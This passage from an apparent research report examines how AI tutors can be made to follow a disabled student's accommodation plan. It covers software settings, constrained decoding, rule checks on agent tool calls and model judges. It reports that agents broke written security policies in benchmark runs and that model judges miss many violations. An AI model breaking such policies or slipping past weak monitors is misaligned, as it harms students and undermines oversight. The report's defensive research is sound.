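Seven of the 11 models did better at writing the next message than at choosing it from multiple-choice options. Their clear weakness was planning several weeks of support. Scores on the two formats aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 25 percent on the multiple-choice questions, while a written answer can usually succeed in two or three ways.

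The 55.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often an assistant would honour accommodations, because these tutors had no accommodation plan to follow. The scoring rule is also far more lenient than the law, since a school can't choose one of Maya's eight lines and skip the rest. Claude Opus 4.7's answers met 28.8 percent of the criteria on average, but that isn't a compliance rate either, because nobody expected one answer to combine them all.

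A tutor could pass this test and still breach a plan. One student refuses a reading task and disrupts the class, and the documented response is to replace the task with something simple, such as a crossword or colouring. If an assistant did that for Maya, the change might be a modification her team never approved.

The score also does not show that tutors do worse with struggling students than with others. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary high-school science and mathematics tutoring, and its best model scored 55.65 percent. It included only questions on which at least three of five models scored below 50 percent. Overall scores like these depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions and set the pass mark.

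*TutorCaseBench* includes one experiment relevant to written plans, in which each tutor received notes on what had and hadn't worked for similar students and was free to ignore them. Success on the next message rose by 9.9 percentage points on average, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 41 to 64.8 percent. Long-term plans got worse, by 5.2 points on average. Most of the lines in Maya's plan are about what to do next, so this is mildly encouraging, though advice about other students is weak evidence of how a tutor would follow an instruction about her.

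### Whether information about the student changes the answer

An accommodation plan can only help if it changes what the assistant writes. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether information in the prompt has this effect, using 75 moments from students' work on linear equations. They gave three models available in 2024 the full prompts and versions with one piece of information removed: the student's correct steps, the student's mistakes, the suggested next step, the skills involved or the hints already shown.

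Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information produced a statistically significant change, which was in Llama3-70B's answers when the student's mistakes were missing. With 15 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is slightly better than even.

But the method could also miss real changes. It counted a change only if the two answers to the same problem were further apart in meaning than answers paired at random, and most random pairs were about different problems. A tutor could stop mentioning the student's mistake altogether and still not reach that threshold. The study is therefore weak evidence that models ignore information about a student. Its approach of removing one thing and keeping the rest the same would work well for testing whether models follow a student's accommodation plan.

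Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested something closer to accommodations in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*. They sent 24 requests to a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions. In the first, the models had no information about the user. In the second, they had an invented profile of someone with ADHD, autism, dyslexia or both ADHD and autism. The third added explicit instructions to the profile, such as using headings and lists and dividing tasks into manageable steps.

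| Average change from no profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | +39 tokens | +84 tokens |
| Headings | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Words in each step | +6 | +13 |

The models clearly reacted, but a model that had been told to make tasks manageable wrote longer steps. Gupta and Buryi count this as useful detail, though it also gives a student with dyslexia more to read. They didn't check whether the answers suited the person in the profile.

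The study also measured how strongly the models encouraged users to hide their condition and act "normal". On a scale from 0 to 4, Claude scored 0.56 with no profile, 0.58 with the profile and 0.31 with the instructions, which told it not to give such advice. For both Claude and the GPT-5 model, including the diagnosis made almost no difference to the score, but the specific instruction lowered it. This fits the earlier advice to send the assistant Maya's accommodations without her diagnosis.

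### A supervised tutor in real classrooms

Simulated conversations can't show whether real students learn. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a mathematics unit wrong, the platform gave either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, an experienced teacher wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and the teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

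| Result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring produced much better immediate results than hints. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is less certain. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers put the chance of a real advantage at 93.6 percent. The trial didn't test LearnLM without a teacher. The published details about the students cover gender, school results and free school meals, but not special educational needs, so they don't show how disabled students did.

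The teachers' edits are at least as useful here as the scores. Teachers sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. Of the drafts they changed, 44.3 percent needed a different pace, 33.6 percent needed to be clearer or better suited to the context, and 19.5 percent had the wrong tone. Pacing edits affected about one in nine of all drafts.

Usually LearnLM had kept asking questions after the student had found the answer. In one such draft it asked a student to explain in their own words why the correct option was right, and the teacher replaced the question with a short explanation. TutorMoments often rewards that kind of question. Some students learn from explaining a correct answer, while others have had enough, and for a student with ADHD the extra exchange may use up attention she needs for the next problem. Maya's plan doesn't settle which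 is better for her, so a tutor would have to judge from how she is doing that day.

The trial also happens to include a case similar to line 2. LearnLM had standing instructions to ask only one question at a time, but in one published draft it asked whether the student could picture a triangular prism and then how many triangles the student could see. The supervising teacher changed only the opening, from "Nearly!" to "Not quite!", and sent both questions. This is a single example, and the two questions could be read as one, but it suggests that a teacher who checks drafts for good teaching may not notice a missed accommodation unless the plan is also on the screen.

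Larger trials have produced smaller gains. *One Click Away* (2026) reports on a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 1.3 percentile ranks per term. Education Week (2026) describes a research brief that found that the strongest results so far come from tools built for human tutors, and that many students don't engage with AI tutors. Those students would benefit little from accommodations delivered through a chat.

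### A test with an actual plan

No published test appears to have given an assistant an actual IEP or Section 504 plan and checked whether it followed it, and the nearest research covers other topics. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) is about drafting plans, as is the randomised study it cites, in which ChatGPT helped novice special education teachers write better goals. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on pairs of questions, only one of which mentioned a disability, and measured the tone, social perception and accuracy of the answers.

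Studies with disabled students as users are also scarce. The Institute of Education Sciences, the US Education Department's research arm, describes a project that uses ChatGPT and human writers to reword mathematics problems so they are easier to read, and tests the new versions in quick randomised trials. Such rewording might have helped the boy who misread "5 times more", but the project doesn't test whether an assistant can keep to one student's plan during a lesson.

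A direct test wouldn't need any real student's records. Special education teachers could write realistic plans, including some with vague phrases like "as appropriate", and agree on the right response to every task before any model sees it. Each item would vary in three ways:

- The assistant has the plan in its context, or it doesn't.
- The task triggers the accommodation, or it is a similar task that doesn't.
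- The task comes early in a session, or late.

That makes eight versions of each item. Here are four items for Maya:

| Line | Task that triggers it | Right response with the plan | Similar task that doesn't | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. One step at a time | Maya asks how to add 2/3 and 1/4 | Ask for one action, then wait | Maya asks what "denominator" means | Give the whole definition |
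| 5. No marks lost for spelling | Grade a history paragraph containing "parliment" | Deduct nothing for the misspelling | Grade a spelling test containing "parliment" | Mark the word wrong |
| 6. Never made to read aloud | Write a rota for reading a chapter to the class | Give Maya no assigned turn | Plan Maya's practice with her reading specialist | Include reading aloud |
| 8. A calculator | Maya asks for 17 × 23 in a task labelled "reasoning" | Make the calculator available | Maya asks for 17 × 23 in a test labelled "calculation" | Don't work it out for her |

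The rota should also count as a failure if the assistant writes the reason next to Maya's name.

Running each task without the plan shows whether the plan made the difference. A version that gives only Maya's diagnosis would also be useful, since schools may assume the diagnosis is enough.

For the late versions, every model should first receive the same scripted hour of conversation. A separate run could let each model continue from its own answers, as it would in a real lesson. Testers would run every version several times.

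Testers should report results for each student and each line, because an overall score can hide a student whom the assistant fails every time.

Scripted students don't fully reproduce how real students behave. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated students learned unnaturally well, and *TutorCaseBench* cites research in which such students rarely got frustrated or resisted advice. A real student like Maya might type half a question, ignore the reply and come back ten minutes later asking for the answer.

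A supervised trial with disabled students could follow, using the UK arrangement. The teacher would see the student's plan beside each draft and label every edit that corrected a failure to follow an accommodation. Researchers could count those edits to measure how often the assistant would have failed on its own, while the teacher's corrections would protect students from most of the failures.

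## Enforcing accommodations in software outside the model

A quiz timer that multiplies Maya's limit by 1.5 works the same way on the fiftieth quiz as on the first, even if her conversation with the tutor has grown long or a summary of it omits the accommodation. Rules that ordinary code can apply shouldn't depend on a language model's recall.

Better models commit fewer breaches but still commit some. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent must follow a company's written policy. GPT-4o broke the policy's security and safety requirements in 52 percent of runs and GPT-5 in 20 percent. Today's models probably break them less often. Hong and colleagues also reviewed the written requirements of three such tests and judged that code could enforce 74 percent of them.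 For 95 percent of those, a simple check was enough, usually one that rejects a forbidden value before a tool receives it.

### Settings in the platform

The simplest design stores a time multiplier for the student, which the quiz software reads when a quiz opens. In Canvas, a widely used learning platform, a teacher enters the student's multiplier on a quiz's moderation page. University of Puget Sound's *How to Add Accommodations for a Student in New Quizzes* uses 1.5 as its example, which is what line 1 requires. The setting then applies to every quiz in the course, according to *How do I add accommodations for a student in New Quizzes?* from Instructure, the company behind Canvas. Maya gets 30 minutes on a 20-minute quiz whether or not an AI wrote the questions.

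That guarantee covers only one course, so if Maya takes six, somebody has to enter 1.5 six times. It also doesn't cover a practice quiz that an AI tutor writes in its chat window, which has no such timer. Closing times can also cause trouble, even though Plymouth-Canton Community Schools' *Navigating Canvas Quiz Accommodations* calls the setting a "set-it-and-forget-it feature". The University of Denver tells its staff that Canvas submits any quiz in progress when the quiz's closing time passes, even if the student has minutes left. If Maya's class starts a 20-minute quiz at 10:00 and the teacher has set it to close at 10:20, she gets no extra time, even though her multiplier is correct.

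Something similar happened in March 2025, when a wrongly configured security setting submitted 10,086 students' college admissions tests before their time was up, according to College Board's *What Happened with the March 8–9 Weekend SAT* (2025). That was just under 4 percent of those who took part. Compass Education Group, a test-preparation firm, says the app submitted the tests at exactly 11:00 a.m. Another such firm, C2 Education, says the fault hit students with extended time especially hard, which is plausible because more of them would still have been working at 11:00.

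Accommodations can also conflict. On Pearson's testing platform, some require a separate version of the test, and a student can take only one version. Pearson's *Accommodation Errors* gives the example of a student whose profile lists both sign language and text-to-speech. The platform delivers one and marks the other "unavailable" in red. However, if someone adds an accommodation after the student has finished, it appears beside the student's name with no error, even though the student took the test without it. The platform records the time of the change, so an investigator could work out what happened, but a parent who saw only the list would think the school had delivered the accommodation.

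Sometimes the feature breaks. In 2018 a testing company switched off text-to-speech in Tennessee's online exams because it was causing problems for everyone, according to Chalkbeat's *After two rocky weeks, Tennessee testing settles down for the homestretch* (2018). About 1 percent of students had read-aloud in their plans, and schools had to rearrange schedules and staff so that adults could read to them. In Oklahoma, the grade 5 and grade 8 writing tests lacked the text-to-speech that some students were due, according to Cognia's *OSTP Administration Update*. In Kentucky, the Office of Assessment and Accountability's *Online Text Reader Feature* described a sporadic fault in the state's text reader. All three states had a person read aloud instead, so a school that automates line 3 still needs an adult who can step in.

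The failure rate of such settings is unknown. California did not specifically track accessibility faults in its early online tests, according to The Hechinger Report. Checking afterwards whether people received their accommodations can take months. The State Bar of California's *2025 February Bar Exam Notices* (2025) show that reviewers were still doing this for unsuccessful applicants six months after an exam on a troubled new platform. A late discovery may not help the student. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Testing Incidents*, if staff find the error only after a test, the district should still send the test for scoring unless the missing accommodation had a significant effect.

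A working software setting makes an accommodation available but doesn't ensure that the student uses it. Michigan State University's *Do students use extended-time testing accommodations?* (2023) reports that nearly 60 percent of middle school students with disabilities were eligible for extended time on a national test, but fewer than 29 percent used it.

### Blocking text that breaks a format

Constrained generation keeps the model's text in a required format as the model writes it. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Before picking, the software gives zero probability to every token the format doesn't allow at that point. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes one tool, Outlines, which turns the format into a finite state machine, a kind of flow chart that tracks which part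 of the format the text has reached.

Suppose an assistant is writing a vocabulary test for Maya, and the school's format requires a word bank before the test can end. The model has just finished question 5. With invented probabilities, and one token standing for each choice, the masking step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Does the format allow it? | Probability after masking |
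|---|---|---|---|
| End the test | 70% | No | 0% |
| Start the word bank | 24% | Yes | 80% |
| Start another question | 6% | Yes | 20% |

The mask keeps the model from finishing until it has written a word bank, which it would probably have left out otherwise. But a bank that lacks the answer to question 3 still fits the format. The school can prevent this omission by having the model put each question and its answer in separate fields. Ordinary code can then shuffle the answers and print them as the word bank.

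*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured the gap between form and content. Its tasks ask models to extract information into JSON, a standard format of labelled fields. All 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. On 115 tasks based on audio, the researchers also switched on the model providers' own enforcement of the format:

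| Model | Valid JSON, enforcement off → on | Correct values, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |

Enforcement made little difference to the values. Some output was still invalid, and GPT-5.4's output was valid less often with enforcement than without it, so a school shouldn't assume that a provider's enforcement option gives the same full guarantee as a mask.

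Researchers disagree about whether masking makes answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models often need to write out their working, and that a rigid format can leave no room for it, which can lead to a wrong answer in a valid format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Both could be right, because the damage may come from demanding an answer without working rather than from blocking tokens that break the format. A tutor's format could include a field for working that Maya never sees.

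*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* shows that a correctly formatted form can contain wrong content. Its Taiwanese system turns an interview into IEP goals, and one field should contain the parent's own words. On ten invented interviews, a small model using a mask produced a valid form every time, but only 7 of its 28 quotes appeared word for word in the interview. After training on 582 examples, 17 of 21 quotes did. The instructions didn't say that quotes had to be exact, so some of the others may be fair paraphrases, but a teacher reading the finished form couldn't tell which ones.

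The mask may also have caused some failures. On 55 further interviews, the trained model produced a valid form every time without the mask and 51 times with it. In the four failures, it kept writing until it reached the 2,048-token limit, although it had used fewer than 500 tokens on the same interviews without the mask. The difference could be due to chance. One suspected cause is that most of the training examples were missing their endings, so the model had rarely been trained on a complete form. A version trained on complete examples produced valid forms for all 55 interviews with the mask.

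### Checking an action before it happens

An assistant that can open quizzes, enter marks or save a reading rota does so by calling tools, and software can check each call before it takes effect:

1. Before the assistant goes into use, someone turns the written policy into rules.
2. The assistant proposes a call, such as "assign a reading turn to student 0412, page 12".
3. A program fetches the facts that the rules need from the school's records and ignores what the assistant claims about them.
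4. If the rules allow the call, it goes ahead. If not, the program blocks it and returns the reason, and the assistant can try something else.

Two systems from late 2026 tested this on τ²-bench. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote 45 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that their program applies the rules exactly as defined. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model draft rules from the written policy and used simpler checks to weed out bad ones. Both tested mostly small open-weight models:

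| Test | Forbidden changes, without rules → with rules | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, three jobs | At least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |

None of these differences in completed tasks is statistically significant, so the rules did little to reduce task completion here. Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the rules compared with 353 without them. In retail, it made nearly as many changes with the rules as without them.

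LeanGuard's figure of zero breaches covers only its 45 rules. When another model judged the same kind of episodes against the full written policy, it flagged 9.7 percent of those run without the rules and 6.5 percent of those run with them. That judge makes mistakes, but the policy also contains requirements that nobody had turned into rules. Similarly, 21 of the 40 violations that NOMOS let through in retail fell under two clauses for which it had no rule.

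Action rules also have no effect on conversation. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that their rules can block tool calls but not what the agent says. Such rules would not stop the assistant from giving Maya four steps in a chat message, because it calls no tool to do so.

Some systems use a second model for checks that code can't do. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a model read the whole conversation before each change, so it can judge whether a customer really agreed. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this design, simulations took 74 percent longer on average, while their own rule checks took microseconds. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses verified code to make the decision, but a model first extracts the facts the code uses. If the model misread a calculation test as a reasoning task, even a correct rule would give Maya a calculator.

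Requirements are harder to enforce than prohibitions, because blocking a wrong action doesn't produce the right one. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore guides the agent through a whole workflow instead of checking single actions. For line 7, a rule could block the next question from opening unless the software had offered Maya a break in the last 20 minutes. LeanGuard supports rules like this, which refer to earlier events and time windows. But while Maya works on one long question, there is no call for the rule to block, so the software still needs a timer to prompt the break.

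The clock also has to keep running from one task to the next. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole violates the policy. If the software restarted the clock with each activity, Maya could do two 15-minute tasks in a row without being offered a break, even though each task would pass its own check.

### Whether the rules match the text

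Code applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. In NOMOS, automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the rules the model drafted for the airline and 13 percent of those for retail. One draft blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that log customers in. Another would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

Those checks only find rules that can't work, so they miss rules that run but misstate the policy. In a separate trial on a phone company's policy, the instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the new rules. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. A school could replay last term's quizzes in the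 same way, and it would quickly notice a rule that changed nearly all of Maya's time limits to something unexpected.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of whether rules match the policy text. The system breaks a policy into small pieces, and a person or a model approves each piece next to its source sentence before anything becomes a rule. On 200 invented policies with known correct answers, the finished rules allowed exactly the right requests in 89 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent when the same model, GPT-6-Luna, wrote the rules directly. On requirements for a university course-registration system, AutoCedar could express 58 of 67 test requests and decided all 58 correctly.

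Even the careful method failed on about one policy in nine. Vatsa and colleagues describe a sentence that lets "band members" download tracks from an album. A model might define a band member as someone in any band, rather than in the band that made the album. The rules would then be consistent but wrong, and no later check could find the mistake. "Vocabulary tests" in line 4 could be misdefined in the same way, so someone on Maya's team has to approve the constraint record before any code relies on it.

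Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 88 written rules for an agent that handles hospital records. Mondl and colleagues had models translate the whole policy into enforceable rules, then replayed recorded runs against them. These rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, although none of those runs broke the 23 hand-coded rules. Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, so the rules may simply be too strict.

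### Where each of Maya's lines belongs

Each of the eight lines has a natural place, though several still depend on something that code can't supply:

| Line | Main mechanism | What code can guarantee | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Time and a half on quizzes | Setting | The longer limit on every quiz in the platform | Closing times, and quizzes elsewhere |
| 2. Directions one step at a time | Model's judgement | One direction field per message, then a wait for her reply | Whether the field contains one step |
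| 3. Text as audio | Setting | An audio button beside every text | Outages, scanned pages and diagrams |
| 4. Word bank on vocabulary tests | Format rule | A bank that contains every answer | The teacher's label for the test |
| 5. No marks lost for spelling | Format rule | No deduction in a "spelling" category | Deductions for spelling under another name |
| 6. Never made to read aloud | Action rule | No assigned turn in a saved rota | Rotas in plain chat, and the teacher's own choices |
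| 7. A break offered every 20 minutes | Setting | An offer when the clock reaches 20 minutes | Work outside the platform |
| 8. A calculator | Setting | The button appears or disappears with the task's label | The label, and sums done in the chat |

For line 5, the grading format would require the model to assign each deduction a category from a fixed list, and code would add up the marks. Maya's list would leave out spelling unless the teacher had labelled the task a spelling test. The model could still take two marks off for "parliment" and label the deduction "clarity", so someone has to read the reasons given for each deduction.

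The platform may be able to enforce line 6 without relying on the assistant. When a teacher asks for a reading rota, the platform can leave Maya off the list of students it sends to the model. If the teacher types her name and the rota includes her as a result, the action rule catches it. If Maya volunteers, the teacher can add her by hand.

Within the platform, and as long as it works, code can guarantee lines 1, 3 and 7, as well as lines 4 and 8 if teachers label their tasks correctly. Five lines out of eight is somewhat below the 74 percent that Hong and colleagues found for business policies. Code can also block the obvious breaches of lines 5 and 6, but for line 2 it can enforce only the layout of the message.

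Counting lines overstates how much code can guarantee, because line 2 applies so often. Suppose a 50-minute tutoring session contains 40 messages, each with a direction. Lines 2 and 3 then apply 40 times each and line 7 twice. Code can guarantee compliance on 42 of those 82 occasions, about half. The other 40 all fall under line 2, which already seemed the line a model was most likely to break. Enforcing the other lines in code helps a little with line 2, since the model has fewer instructions to follow at once.

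Most of the work is in the setup. LeanGuard's 45 rules took 583 lines of code, and people reviewed and corrected the rules by hand. A school platform could spread that work across students. For example, extra time needs only one rule, which reads each student's multiplier from the constraint record. But the vendor may never write a rule for an accommodation that only one student in the district has. That student would depend on the model to follow it, while classmates with common accommodations would have theirs guaranteed by software.

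### When nobody foresaw the case

The software should require Maya's quiz limit to be at least 1.5 times the class limit, not exactly 1.5 times. If a fire alarm interrupts the quiz, her teacher may try to add ten minutes to her limit when the class comes back. An exact rule would block that change, and Maya would lose time. Whoever writes the rule has to consider whether a teacher might reasonably want to give more or less time than it specifies.

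Customer-service rules have the same problem. One NOMOS rule, based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues later found that it blocked more than the sentence forbids. On other tasks, which normally required the agent to use details it found in files, their rules against planted instructions cut task completion by up to 76 percentage points. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers faced with overly strict rules may turn the protection off. A teacher with 25 students waiting might also turn it off.

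An override can prevent that if it is narrow. A teacher could always give Maya more time, but the software would require the case manager's approval to give her less. In both cases, it would record who made the change and why.

These systems handle missing information in a way that doesn't suit accommodations. LeanGuard blocks an action whenever it can't find a fact that a rule needs. That is sensible for a refund, because the customer can wait. But if the quiz software can't load Maya's record and blocks her quiz, she can't start while her classmates work. It would be better for the software to alert the teacher, who can start the quiz manually with a 30-minute limit.

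## Checking answers and showing that the plan was honoured

Code can give each of the assistant's messages a single field for directions, but it can't check whether that field holds one step or four. Something has to read each message and make that check before Maya sees it. The school may also have to show months later that she got what her plan required, and it can't do that unless the software keeps a record.

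### Draft, check, revise

A checking loop holds each answer back until it passes:

1. The assistant writes a draft, which the application doesn't display.
2. The application finds the constraint records that apply to the task and runs a checker for each one.
3. If the draft fails, the application returns it to the model with a description of the fault, and the model revises it.
4. If the draft passes every check, the application releases it.
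5. After a set number of failed attempts, the application passes the task to a person or shows a safe message that someone wrote in advance.

For line 2, the description might be "This message asks Maya to find a common denominator and then add the numerators. Keep only the first action." Describing the error helps the model correct it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 corrected its answers to all nine test instructions in fewer than five rounds when the checker described what was wrong. When the checker reported only that an answer had failed, GPT-4.1 did not correct three of the nine within the limit and took 11 rounds to correct another.

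Some models make poor use of even perfect feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight revisions on tasks such as hitting an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining fault. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the constraints in 99.8 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99 percent, but Qwen3.7 Plus managed only 69 percent and the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, 17.4 percent. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and those that had done so were much less likely to recover. An application could therefore stop as soon as a draft repeats, rather than keep Maya waiting through further rounds.

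### Programs and model judges

A program gives the same result every time. It suits line 1, where the checker only has to compare two numbers, and Xu and colleagues recommend programs for all constraints on format. But programs can be wrong. When Xu and colleagues updated their checkers to the latest public version, the reference answers to three tasks stopped passing. A school or vendor should rerun a set of known answers after every update.

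A model judge can assess meaning, which line 2 requires. The most encouraging figures come from SEQUOR, the benchmark of 50-turn conversations. Canaverde and colleagues had two models write answers that obeyed a constraint and others that deliberately broke it. The judge they chose, GPT-oss-120B, wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of the compliant answers and wrongly accepted 0.7 percent of the violating ones.

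Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 drafts break a rule. At those error rates, the judge releases 796.5 of the 900 good drafts and, on average, 0.7 of the 100 bad ones. The share of released answers that break the rule is:

0.7 ÷ (796.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.09%

If the judge instead missed 10 percent of violations, it would release 10 bad drafts, and the share of released drafts with violations would be 10 ÷ 806.5, or about 1.2 percent. Either result is a large improvement on 10 percent. But the judge also sends back about a fifth of all drafts, and roughly half of those have nothing wrong with them.

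The 0.7 percent is probably too optimistic for a tutor. A model that has to break a ban on bullet points will probably use many of them, whereas a tutor typically breaks line 2 by adding half a sentence about what comes next. Canaverde and colleagues had also removed constraints that three judges, including GPT-oss-120B, often disagreed about, so GPT-oss-120B tended to agree with the other two on those that remained.

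### Violations that nobody planned

Judges do much worse on violations that models commit by accident. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints in a small model's answers as met, partly met or broken. Since 555 were met, a judge that approved everything would have been right 85 percent of the time. The most accurate judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8 percent of the time. It found some violations but also rejected some constraints that were met.

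Partly met constraints were the hardest to judge, and most judges marked them as met more often than as partly met. One example of a partly met constraint is a message that gives Maya the first step and then summarises the rest. When Lee and colleagues asked for each verdict five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave inconsistent answers on 5.2 percent of constraints, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning did so on 14.7 percent.

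In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) studied research proposals that models had revised after requests such as "make it more novel". Human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The model judge, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 depending on which model wrote the proposal, failed only 5 of those 30. The pass mark was lenient, because a proposal that stretched a constraint could still pass. But a separate judge that rated constraints one at a time marked none of 486 as violated, while human raters marked 27.

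How many failures a judge misses also depends on how much text it sees. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), people identified 78 failures in documents that models had drafted section by section. As the judge, Gemma 4 31B accepted 68 of them when it saw the whole document and 45 when it saw only the passage the constraint covered.

The last column below applies each judge's error rates to the same assistant, which breaks the rule in 10 percent of its drafts:

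| Judge | Violations missed | Good answers rejected | Violations among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, tested by Canaverde and colleagues | 0.7% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Invented judge | 10% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B with the passage only, tested by Goldstein and colleagues | 58% | 3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, tested by Kruthof | 83% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B with the whole document, tested by Goldstein and colleagues | 87% | 1% | 9% |

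Checking with either of the bottom two judges would remove hardly any violations. The figures probably exaggerate the problem for line 2, because a tutoring message is much shorter than a research proposal. Goldstein and colleagues also chose their sample partly based on an earlier judge's verdicts, so the sample doesn't show how often Gemma is wrong in general. A vendor would have to test its own judge on real tutoring messages labelled by people who know the plans.

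The judge for line 2 should therefore get the constraint record, some examples of acceptable steps and the one message it is checking, but not an hour of conversation. It also needs any information that determines whether the line applies, such as a label marking the task as a spelling test. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that feedback from a judge that lacks the material it needs can be worse than no feedback, and that the damage builds up over repeated revisions.

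The list of constraints can also be wrong. *IF-RewardBench* had reviewers check for entries that were vague, missing, expired, invented or misworded. A judge given last year's plan would keep sending back correct answers until they matched it.

Any score from a model judge should be reported with the name of the judge. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models barely changed. Even the two judges that agreed most often differed on about one judged item in 18. If a vendor reports that its tutor follows accommodations 97 percent of the time, a district should ask which judge produced the figure and how that judge's decisions compare with those of teachers.

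### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that the judge spots this assistant's violations as reliably as it spots any others. Suppose the assistant writes "multiply both sides by 12 and simplify" because it treats these two steps as one. A judge that learned from similar text may also count them as one, so its miss rate on the violations that actually occur could be far higher than its average.

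*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a judge from another company should therefore help, but only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judging model were often wrong about the same items.

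Adding more judges has the same limitation. Two judges that each miss 10 percent of violations will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but the full 10 percent if they always miss the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the effect of shared errors when judges vote on which of two systems is better. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, the winner's lead was statistically significant when every vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

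Retries can increase the share of violations among released answers. Suppose the 10 percent of bad drafts all come from tasks where the assistant breaks the rule every time it tries. With an original draft and two revisions, the judge has three chances to miss a violation on each of these tasks. The share rises from 0.09 to 0.23 percent with SEQUOR's error rates, and from 1.2 to 2.9 percent if the judge misses one violation in ten.

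### How many clean results are enough

A school that has seen no failures still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If an assistant fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to show a rate below 1 percent.

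Maya's 60 quizzes in a year are too few to provide this evidence. Even if all 60 have the right time limit, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 5 percent. A vendor can run thousands of scripted quizzes before the school year starts, but it may not need to for a timer, because engineers can read the timer's rule and test the cases likely to break it, such as a 15-minute quiz, a quiz with a fixed closing time and a student who has just joined the course.

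Line 2 does need the large numbers, but 300 messages from a few long sessions aren't 300 independent tests, because one message with too many steps makes another more likely. A fairer test would use 300 separate sessions with different tasks. The result would apply only to the version tested, so the vendor would have to repeat at least some of the testing when it changed the model.

The formula also depends on counting every failure, and a checker can miss some. If it catches one violation in six, as Kruthof's judge did, 300 clean verdicts show only that the true violation rate is below about 6 percent.

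### The student hidden by the average

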